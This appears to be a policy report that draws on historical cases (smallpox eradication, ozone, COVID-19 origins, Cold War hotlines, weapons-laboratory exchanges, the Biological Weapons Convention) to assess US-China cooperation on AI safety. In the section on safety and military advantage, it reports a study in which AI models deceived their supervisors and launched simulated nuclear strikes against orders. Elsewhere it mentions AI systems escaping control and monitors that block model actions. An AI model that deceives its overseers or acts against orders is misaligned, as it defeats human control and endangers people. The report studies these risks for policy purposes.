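Scientists still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. An international team that worked with Chinese scientists there in early 2021 called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) said that every hypothesis remained open and that the team had struggled to get raw data. China then rejected a second phase of the investigation that would have included laboratory audits. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory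 origin more likely, though with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO expert group concluded that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it had requested.

The dispute shows how hard it can be to investigate an accident in a rival's country. A government with something to hide will refuse to open its laboratories to foreigners, but so may one that knows its laboratories were not responsible. A refusal therefore proves little, though the rival will probably treat it as a confession. Investigators of an escaped AI system would want training records, internal messages and perhaps the model itself, which are at least as sensitive as anything in a virus laboratory.

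COVID-19 vaccines did not lead the United States and China to cooperate either. American and Chinese companies each developed one within about a year, and both governments used their supplies to build goodwill abroad. The United States had needed Soviet vaccine against smallpox because no other country could make enough. This time each side could protect its own population without the other's help, so it lost little by refusing to cooperate.

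President Trump gave formal notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave the WHO. President Biden cancelled the notice in January 2021, and Trump gave notice again after returning to office in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a report by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the WHO. The United States has also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which governments negotiated in response to the pandemic.

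### The Pandemic Agreement

The other members went on without the United States and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It is meant to improve how countries prevent and respond to pandemics. They left the hardest part to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies developed from them. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

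Negotiators missed their original May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, though Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports "significant progress". Three more rounds are due between January and March 2027. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the members still aim to have the annex ready for the assembly in May.

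The argument is mostly between rich and developing countries. Rebel News reports that in a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO quick access to a target of 20% of their output of relevant products, at least half of it as a donation. Developing countries want assurance that they will receive something in return for their samples. But wealthier countries want users to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (2026). If nobody knew who had used a sequence, it would be hard to make that user share the vaccine. In September 2026, delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026).

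These governments are stuck on who gets what, which is the bargaining problem Fearon described. They all accept that pandemics are dangerous, having lived through one, and most of the countries on opposing sides are not enemies. An AI agreement to report incidents or share testing methods would raise similar questions about what countries received in exchange, even without considering military uses.

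The annex is poor evidence about hostile states in particular, because the United States stopped taking part in the negotiations in 2025 and the talks therefore do not show whether it and China could agree. They do suggest that having recently experienced a disaster gives governments a reason to negotiate but does not necessarily make the terms easier to settle.

### Comparing the three cases

The six questions set out at the start of the report give these answers:

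| Question | Smallpox | Ozone | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harmful activity add to state power? | There was no activity to give up | Barely, though halons had military uses | Perhaps, if the virus came from research |
| Does the harm strike all states? | By 1958, mainly poorer ones | Yes, but unequally | Yes |
| Does a state's safety depend on its rival? | Little, though eradication needed both | Increasingly, as other countries' production grew | Greatly at first, less once it had vaccines |
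| Can each side see cheating without exposing secrets? | Mostly, since cases are visible | Mostly, since factories and trade leave records | No, since investigators wanted laboratory data |
| Have governments measured the danger and accepted the result? | Yes | By 1987, after years of dispute | The harm, but not the origin |
| Is there a cheap substitute or remedy? | Yes, a vaccine | Yes, new chemicals | Yes, but each side made its own |

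The degree of hostility does not explain the results very well. The United States and the Soviet Union were on opposite sides of a proxy war when the intensified smallpox programme began. In early 2020 the United States and China had a trade dispute and a growing military rivalry, but they had just signed a partial trade deal. If hostility alone decided whether rivals could cooperate, COVID-19 should have been the easier case. Whether relations were improving or worsening may have mattered more, since American relations with China were getting worse, while those with the Soviet Union had recovered somewhat from the crises of the early 1960s.

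Among possible AI agreements, incident notification is a much smaller commitment than verified restraint, but in these cases restraint proved easier. States carried out a restraint agreement on CFCs, while a duty to report outbreaks failed to produce the openness that other countries wanted. Governments lost almost nothing by giving up spray cans, but full disclosure about Wuhan might have hurt China's leaders badly, partly because they could have been held responsible for a worldwide disaster. Notification is a small commitment only if the country that reports an accident does not expect to be punished for it.

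The most important difference between these cases and AI may be blame. Nobody caused smallpox, and many countries contributed to ozone loss, with the largest contributor leading the effort to stop it. An AI system that escaped human control would have a known or suspected builder, whose government would face much the same temptations as China's did in 2020. It might delay, withhold records or accuse the other side of sabotage. The rival would have its own reasons to assume the worst. A confidential channel between technical staff, modeled on Henderson's habit of raising problems in private, could be a partial remedy because neither government would have to admit fault. It would work best for small failures that officials could still keep out of the news.

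All three dangers eventually had a cheap remedy, so a remedy cannot be enough by itself to make rivals cooperate. The rivals cooperated when they needed each other to apply it. Smallpox eradication needed Soviet vaccine and American money, and American cuts in CFCs would have achieved little by 2100 without cuts elsewhere. A way of making AI systems safe that each country could adopt alone would be very welcome, but it would give the two governments much less reason to negotiate than one that protected a country only if its rival also used it.

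Three cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters, because there are more possible explanations than cases and several conditions changed together. For ozone, for instance, the evidence, the substitutes and East-West relations all improved between 1985 and 1987. The cases are also famous, and researchers often pick smallpox and ozone because they succeeded. CSIS chose smallpox for a series on past cooperation between rivals. A less selective list would include the malaria campaign, which had the same sponsor as the smallpox campaign, ran in the same years and also targeted a disease that crossed borders. The Soviet Union viewed the malaria campaign with suspicion, but it failed mainly because the remedy stopped working.

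These agreements also did not require any state to give up something it valued as a weapon. Smallpox eradication came closest. The Soviet Union secretly developed a highly lethal strain of the virus for military use during the Cold War, according to Not Even Past, but the eradication programme had not required it to promise not to.

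## Historical cases in which the danger was also a weapon

Nuclear weapons posed a harder problem than smallpox or ozone loss, and one closer to that of advanced AI. From the 1950s on, the United States and the Soviet Union both feared that an accident or a false alarm could start a war neither wanted, but each relied on its nuclear weapons to deter the other.

### The hotline

Both superpowers had proposed better communications between their leaders before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to the official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), the United States put the idea into a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added it to its own draft in July. Neither proposal made progress at first because both were part of plans for general disarmament, and Moscow would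 not separate its measures from the rest. In December, two months after the crisis, Washington suggested a separate agreement on a link, and the two sides signed one on 20 June 1963. The crisis probably persuaded both governments to stop holding the idea back for a larger agreement.

The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government wrote in its own language and supplied the other with four sets of equipment to receive it. The United States sold the Soviet Union encoding machines. Each side prepared the cipher keys for its own outgoing messages and sent them through the other's embassy, the Americans through the Soviet embassy in Washington and the Soviets through the American embassy in Moscow. This let the two enemies share a coded line without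 revealing the codes they used elsewhere.

Neither side gave up any military capability under the hotline agreement. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that more encompassing measures would follow. Within weeks, in August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Relations were therefore already improving when the hotline opened at the end of that month, so either fear or better relations could explain the hotline.

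The United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, including to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The agreement of 17 July 1984 to add fax machines is a clearer test of the part fear played, because relations were poor at the time. Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on missiles in Europe the previous November, and the Soviet Union was about to boycott the Los Angeles Olympics. The notes to the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) explain that fax let leaders exchange messages much faster and send maps and charts. A thaw in relations cannot explain the agreement, although it only improved an existing link.

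A channel can survive a collapse in relations and still go unused. In November 2024 the Kremlin said that its crisis line with the White House was not in use, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says Russia-US hotline to deflate crisis not in use* (2024). The Star (2024) adds that the presidents had a newer protected line that could carry video, but had not used it recently to contact each other. The presidents' last listed phone call was on 12 February 2022, twelve days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The two countries' armed forces, however, had opened their own line at the start of that war. Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far* reports that by late November 2022 they had used it once, apart from regular tests, when the American side called to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. Because this line was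 created as the war began, it is even better evidence than the 1984 upgrade that fear alone can open a channel between hostile states.

### Nuclear accidents and incidents at sea

On 30 September 1971, as relations were improving, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, which they had negotiated alongside the SALT talks. Each side promised to maintain its precautions against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or any unidentified object on its missile-warning systems, if it could create a risk of war. Each would also give notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other. The agreement did not require either side to give up weapons or accept inspections, and each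 decided for itself which precautions were adequate.

This is the closest Cold War model for incident notification in AI, and its record was patchy. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, apparently learned of it from the press and complained to President Carter. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported American missile launches that had not happened, and Moscow kept this secret for years. Whether the agreement strictly covered such false alarms is debatable, but they could have led to an accidental war.

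The Soviet Union was more open in October 1986, when an explosion and fire crippled one of its missile submarines near Bermuda. Gorbachev told President Reagan within about a day. Relations had improved by then, but the accident would also have been hard to hide. A false alarm inside a command bunker was easy to hide and embarrassing to admit, and the same could be true of a laboratory's brief loss of control over an AI system.

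The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a danger that sailors met regularly. American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed each other closely, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit in Moscow. Détente had clearly begun, but the United States was still fighting North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Seventeen days before the signing, Nixon had ordered the mining of Haiphong, the North Vietnamese port where Soviet ships unloaded.

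Under the agreement, ships had to stay out of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions and keep far enough away to avoid a collision. They could no longer practise attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. The agreement set no minimum distance and did not cover submerged submarines, so each navy could go on watching the other. Officers from both sides met every year to go over complaints.

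The Incidents at Sea agreement restrained captains, but neither navy had to give up a ship, a weapon or a mission. It was also fairly easy to enforce, because the other ship's crew saw every violation and could respond in kind. Serious incidents became less frequent, and the reviews continued after détente collapsed at the end of the 1970s. In February 1988, two months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed as its own. Friendlier relations between the leaders had not settled which waters the American ships could sail through.

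Washington asked for the talks in 1968, when relations were poor, because it feared collisions. That fear doesn't explain why Moscow waited until 1970 to accept. Moscow probably accepted because relations had thawed, and perhaps also because its navy was growing and had more ships at risk each year.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from going off unless someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s. It had good reason to want them on Soviet weapons too, because a disobedient Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American precautions in a public speech, partly in the hope that Soviet officials would copy them. The speech revealed the general idea but not the design. The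 Soviet Union later controlled its weapons with codes, though it is unclear how much American hints contributed.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats American cooperation with the Soviet Union on the locks as a precedent for AI, since the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own benefit. But China was refused similar help. Chinese specialists asked Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, for help with the locks when he visited their nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in 1982. According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), the Department of Energy refused on the ground that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, a decision Agnew thought very short-sighted.

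The legal argument for the refusal looks weak, because the treaty bans assistance to stop nuclear weapons spreading to states that lack them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Hostility does not explain the refusal well either, since Washington and Beijing were on fairly good terms in 1982 and both opposed Moscow. The officials may have been cautious about weapons secrets. They also had a military reason to hesitate, because a safety device can make an arsenal more usable. A government that trusts its locks can give weapons to distant units and keep more of them ready to fire. The refusal may not have kept the technology from China for long, since by 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might have supplied it.

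### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and became the main American advocate of exchanges with China's weapons scientists. His account of them is the fullest available, but he is defending a programme he helped create and a laboratory that critics accused of losing secrets.

Chinese scientists had visited Los Alamos since 1978, mostly to see its civilian physics research. The contacts grew more sensitive in June 1990, a year after the killings around Tiananmen Square, when five Americans toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Three of the five worked with American intelligence on foreign weapons, and their hosts knew it. In 1994, a Chinese delegation that included weapons scientists visited the three American weapons laboratories and asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the Department of Energy refused.

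Hecker had reasons to want more contact. In 1994 he and his colleagues concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe. The warheads seemed to lack a design that would prevent a significant nuclear yield if the explosives accidentally went off at one point, and explosives that were more resistant to fire and shock. Some of the Chinese scientists wanted to discuss these problems.

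However, safety was hard to separate from military power. In October 1994, Hecker's hosts told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, and they carried one out that same week without telling him. Their explanation was true but incomplete. China did demonstrate the less sensitive explosives in another test, in July 1996. But according to a recent history by Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, the 1994 test proved the principles behind a more advanced type of warhead and later helped China to put several on one missile.

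In July 1994, the State Department authorised exchanges between the American and Chinese laboratories but limited them to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and the Americans never got to work on the design problems that had worried them most. Officials from half a dozen agencies supervised the contacts, because many in Washington worried about spying and about China's links with Pakistan and North Korea. Workshops began in 1996, the year of a military crisis over Taiwan, and joint projects followed in 1997. In June 1998, the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear material.

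The same laboratories had much more freedom to work with Russia in those years than with China. Relations with Russia were friendlier, and the breakup of the Soviet Union had left weapons and material in obvious danger. Relative gains were also less of a concern with Russia. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45, so American and Russian scientists dealt with each other as equals, while China had far more to learn.

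An investigation by a congressional committee under Christopher Cox then ended the exchanges with China. The committee began in 1998 by investigating American companies that had helped China with satellite launches, and in October it added the weapons laboratories. In 1995, an informant had shown the CIA that China had details of the W88, an advanced American warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen designs for the most modern American weapons. In March 1999 the *New York Times* published a sensational story about spying at Los Alamos, and it later admitted that it had fallen short of its standards. The laboratory dismissed one scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

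China did obtain secrets. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that espionage had probably sped up parts of China's weapons programme, though China more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. But Hecker maintains that nobody has proved spying at Los Alamos, and nothing in his account connects the loss of the W88 details with the joint work on safeguards. The panel wanted the government to weigh the risks of laboratory contacts against their value for safety and non-proliferation. Congress ignored this advice, American agencies strongly discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off the weapons laboratories. The spying allegations were probably not the only cause, because American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and China suspended arms control talks in protest.

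A dispute over reputations kept the exchanges from resuming even after relations improved, contrary to what Gray's argument implies. In 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell said that relations with China were the best since Nixon's first visit. Senior Chinese weapons scientists wanted to resume work, but General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw the weapons programme, first required a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". According to Hecker, the theft allegations had humiliated China's weapons pioneers at home, where even relatives seemed to believe them.

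Safety work continued with Chinese civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Hecker believes that some of these improvements reached China's weapons sites, but concedes that the Americans could no longer observe those sites directly. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security. In July 2026, the training centre hosted an unofficial meeting of experts instead.

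Suspicion damaged the cooperation least when civilians worked together to guard material that neither government wanted terrorists to have. It did the most damage at the weapons laboratories, where each side could learn more about the other's dangers but could also steal more. For AI, RAND suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on incident reporting and procedures for managing risk. It also points out that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. Hecker's account supports this, since the 1994 agreement grew out of more than a decade of visits.

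### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons come closest to a danger that would strike everyone, since a contagious disease can spread to the attacker's side as well as the target's. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, during détente, and took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types or in quantities that had no peaceful justification.

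The United States gave up very little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, after advisers told him that they were unreliable on the battlefield and added little to a country with nuclear arms. Such weapons might also have given poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. The Soviet Union signed too, and neither side asked for inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

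The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to do civilian medical and agricultural work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no proof of the programme's size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992.

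The common danger did not prevent the cheating, partly because an epidemic would follow from using the weapons rather than owning them. Soviet leaders could therefore hope to hold a stockpile in reserve at little risk to themselves. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, which made its effects easier to confine to a target. Smallpox does spread, but a government that planned to use it could vaccinate its own people first. After the eradication campaign succeeded, other countries stopped vaccinating, which made smallpox a more effective weapon.

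Distrust also mattered, because neither side could check on the other and so American honesty did not reassure Moscow. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites and found nothing. *Arms Control* (2021), by Eric Edelman for the American defence research institute CSBA, describes how spy planes and satellites made the nuclear agreements of the 1970s possible after the Soviet Union had refused inspections on its territory. But a satellite that can count missile silos cannot tell a vaccine factory from one that grows anthrax, and it would have similar trouble telling a safe AI training run from a forbidden one.

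The Soviet Union built up Biopreparat during the warmest years of détente, which is a problem for the view that political relations decide everything. A supporter of that view could reply that détente was too shallow to count as rapprochement, and that Russia admitted the programme only after the Cold War had ended. That may be right, but if détente was too shallow to count, the thaw of 1972 cannot also explain why that year's arms agreements succeeded.

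Sverdlovsk also suggests that a ban on a type of AI system that nobody can verify could make an agreement to report AI incidents less reliable. The Soviet government could not be honest about the anthrax leak without admitting that it had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. A state that secretly built a banned AI system would have the same reason to stay silent if the system escaped.

The comparison with AI is limited because a stockpile of anthrax endangers its owner only if someone makes a mistake, as at Sverdlovsk, whereas a misaligned AI system could act against its developers even if everyone followed the rules. A government that believed this would have a stronger reason to keep its promise than Soviet leaders had. Without that belief, it would see AI as a useful weapon and think it was very unlikely to be caught breaking the promise.

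### Measures that inform and measures that restrain

The agreements fared differently largely because a state could gain so much more by breaking some than others.

| Agreement | What a state gave up | What it could gain by cheating | Would the other side notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Nothing | A chance to mislead in a crisis | Perhaps, but only afterwards |
| Accidents agreement (1971) | Secrecy about some failures | Less embarrassment | Only if the failure was visible |
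| Incidents at Sea (1972) | Some aggressive manoeuvres | A little harassment | At once |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A whole class of weapons | Weapons its rival had destroyed | Not reliably for about 15 years |

The hotline and the accidents agreement gave each side information without limiting its forces, which is why they were easy to sign and lasted through years of bad relations. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that confidence-building measures in general are unlikely to deter aggression, but can give early warning when one side departs from the behaviour the other has come to expect. As an example of their weakness, it notes that in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures, because it was at war in Ukraine and the measures were voluntary. Telling an enemy how many troops are in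 a district does far more harm in wartime than answering a teleprinter, so measures that share information last only while that information has little military value.

Restraint can also last, as it did under the Incidents at Sea agreement, if each side gives up little and can see the other's violations. Limits on valuable weapons have a worse record between enemies. SALT and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles came as relations improved, and satellites or inspectors could check compliance. Edelman thinks agreements to cap and reduce arsenals became relatively easy once the Soviet Union was no longer hostile, but adds that Moscow also had to correct its own violations first.

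These cases cannot show how far the agreements were due to fear and how far to improved relations, because the two usually occurred together. The hotline came only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and relations had already begun to improve by then. The accidents agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, SALT and the Incidents at Sea agreement were all signed between September 1971 and May 1972. These decisions were also not independent, since the same leaders wanted a successful summit and had reason to sign whatever was ready.

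A few episodes had either fear or good relations, but not both. The governments improved the hotline in 1984 and opened a military line in 2022, both times when relations were terrible. In 1958, by contrast, a conference of experts in Geneva on preventing surprise attack broke up without conclusive results, although both sides had feared such an attack for years. Good relations were not enough either. They did not stop the Soviet biological programme in the 1970s or restart the laboratory exchanges in 2004. Fear by itself seems able to sustain a communication channel that requires little of either side. None of these episodes involves two openly hostile states accepting a verified limit on a weapon they both wanted, so they provide little evidence about whether a greater fear could bring that about.

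A state that feared nuclear accidents could also reduce the danger without falling behind its rivals, because locks, less sensitive explosives and better designs made warheads safer to own and, if anything, more useful. It is not yet clear how often the same research will make an AI system both safer and more powerful.

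## How far safety cooperation overlaps with military advantage

### Safer systems are often more useful ones

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main methods for making AI models behave as their developers intend, also made them worth paying for. In RLHF, people compare several answers to the same request, and a second program learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the model to produce answers that this program scores highly. Before this training, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives, and afterwards it does roughly what the user asked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives RLHF as an example of a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that work on safety also improves performance.

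Armed forces also want AI systems that follow orders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that defence contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies to build military tools on their most advanced models. They also describe two studies that might make commanders hesitate to deploy such tools. In a 2024 study, five general-purpose models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all of them tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, the models sometimes deceived their supervisors or launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. A way to prevent this behaviour would reduce the risk of an AI system starting a war, but it would also remove a reason for armed forces not to deploy one.

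Sharing such a method makes everyone safer if the rival would deploy the system without it, but gives the rival a weapon sooner if it would otherwise wait until the system was reliable. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. RLHF is different because it changes the model itself, so a government that shared a better version would also share part of the knowledge needed to build a good model.

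Some safety work overlaps less with performance. Monitoring software, for example, can watch a model's actions from outside and block suspicious ones. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could evaluate such software together at less risk than they could evaluate the models themselves.

### What dangerous-capability tests reveal

A dangerous-capability test measures the worst a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected network. Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, or they may underestimate the danger. Elicitation techniques can also improve a model in ordinary use. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A developer who wants a dangerous ability can also use a scored test to measure progress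 towards it. Some tests contain secrets, because estimating what an AI attack could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

Safety findings are also useful intelligence. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic said it could not release its Mythos model publicly because the model was so good at finding holes in cyber-defences. According to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), Chinese state media were sceptical at first, then noted the model's "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". China had also learned from Anthropic's safety warning what an American laboratory could do. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist quoted in the same article, says it is hard to distinguish data used to monitor safety from information that matters for development.

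Two governments could use the same tests and keep their scores secret. Each would learn more about its own systems without revealing those systems' capabilities to the other. But neither would know whether the other had found a serious problem or done anything about it.

### Which research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues judge possible cooperation by four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. They apply these to four areas of research:

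| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if checks cover only agreed claims | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | A rival could plant a flaw that hides its cheating |
| Shared protocols | Very little | Very little | Avoidable | Little, though states may push standards that favour them |
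| Infrastructure | Possible | Possible, but easier to detect on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or hidden ways in |
| Evaluation methods | Mostly indirect, as developers chase scores | Yes, if they include elicitation techniques | Yes for cyber-attack tests, little for tests of bias | Little for shared questions, more for joint testing |

The paper finds verification methods and protocols the most suitable for cooperation, and infrastructure and evaluations more difficult, though it does not rule out either. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. All 22 authors list affiliations in Europe or North America, so Chinese officials might well rate the risks differently.

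The favourable rating for verification applies to research on methods, which is much less sensitive than using them. Engineers could develop a way to measure the computing power used in training, publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. Using the method would mean letting a rival's inspectors or instruments into working data centres, and the rival might also learn about the hardware and security systems.

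### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is why arms control in general is rare. Arms races are expensive, so both sides could gain by agreeing to limit them. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. In Coe and Vaynman's account, states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy defeat them in a war. They therefore consider the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, that each side fears the other will cheat, to be incomplete.

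In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. Monitoring must be strong enough to make cheating unprofitable. But it must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to use the information for an attack or an arms build-up. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, the first condition is roughly

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

- **λ** is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds.
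- **τ** is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is the most that the deal can offer the state as a reward for compliance.
- **G** is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished.
- **k** is what the attempt costs.

With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, monitoring has to catch at least 44% of attempts. If monitoring that caught more than 60% would reveal too much, the two states could agree on any level from 44% to 60%. But if secret arming were faster, with λ at 0.15, monitoring would have to catch 76%, and no deal would be possible.

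Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring did not risk exposing other secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The states could make monitoring as thorough as necessary, so they would not need to trust each other or give up their ambitions. This contradicts Gray's view that opposed aims are the main obstacle. Hostility still matters in Coe and Vaynman's model, however, because exposing a secret is dangerous only if the other side might use it.

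Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of this. By 1996, Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but he continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that he feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. Washington therefore never got the assurance it wanted, and invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because they might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers' most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. The arms races Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes their cases important but does not mean that fear of exposure caused all of that spending.

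Their model does not include a danger shared by both states. If cheating could also bring disaster on the cheat, the gain from cheating (G) would be smaller. In the example with λ at 0.1, reducing G from 60 to 40 would lower the share of attempts that monitoring has to catch from 44% to 22%. Whether a shared danger would make inspections safe to accept is less clear. The watching state might hesitate to use what it had learned to restart a race that endangered everyone. But it might think that using the information to sabotage the other side's data centres would make the world safer.

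### Telling military from civilian AI

Later research on 24 kinds of armament traces the trade-off to two features of a technology. One is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The harder this is, the more monitoring they need to detect cheating. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because wider use means an inspector is likely to see more of a state's other secrets.

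| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses are easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits with several kinds of monitoring | Warships: limits without inspections |
| **Uses are hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: peaceful use with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: no agreed limits |

Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they were easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964, the superpowers discussed a freeze on these missiles. Both had spy satellites, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted inspections to tell them apart, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so the United States stopped asking for inspections. The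 1972 limits followed this change in the weapons as well as a thaw in relations.

In talks on an anti-satellite weapons ban, which began in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said they would not use the Shuttle as a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove this. Inspections might have helped, but American officials feared exposing other military and commercial secrets.

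AI seems to belong in the same category as anti-satellite weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, contrasts it with nuclear technology in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), since the line between power stations and bombs is fairly clear. The same AI model can help with scientific research and with killing people. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. AI is also spreading through offices, laboratories and armies, so an inspection could expose both trade and military secrets.

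The research on 24 armaments goes beyond its evidence in implying that limits on AI will face insurmountable obstacles. It left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and much of AI's military value comes from improving other weapons. It also assumes that states want to restrict military uses and keep civilian ones. An agreement to prevent loss of control would not need this distinction, because a very large training run could be dangerous whoever conducted it. Governments could limit all such runs and monitor the chips, which are physical, specialised and expensive. But they would lose the civilian benefits of those runs, and inspectors would still have to enter buildings full of other secrets.

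### What each kind of agreement would reveal

In dialogue, the lowest step on the scale of agreements, each government mainly reveals its worries. The two governments could also act separately on the same public research. American and Chinese scientists already collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China has been the largest foreign partner in American AI safety research since 2017.

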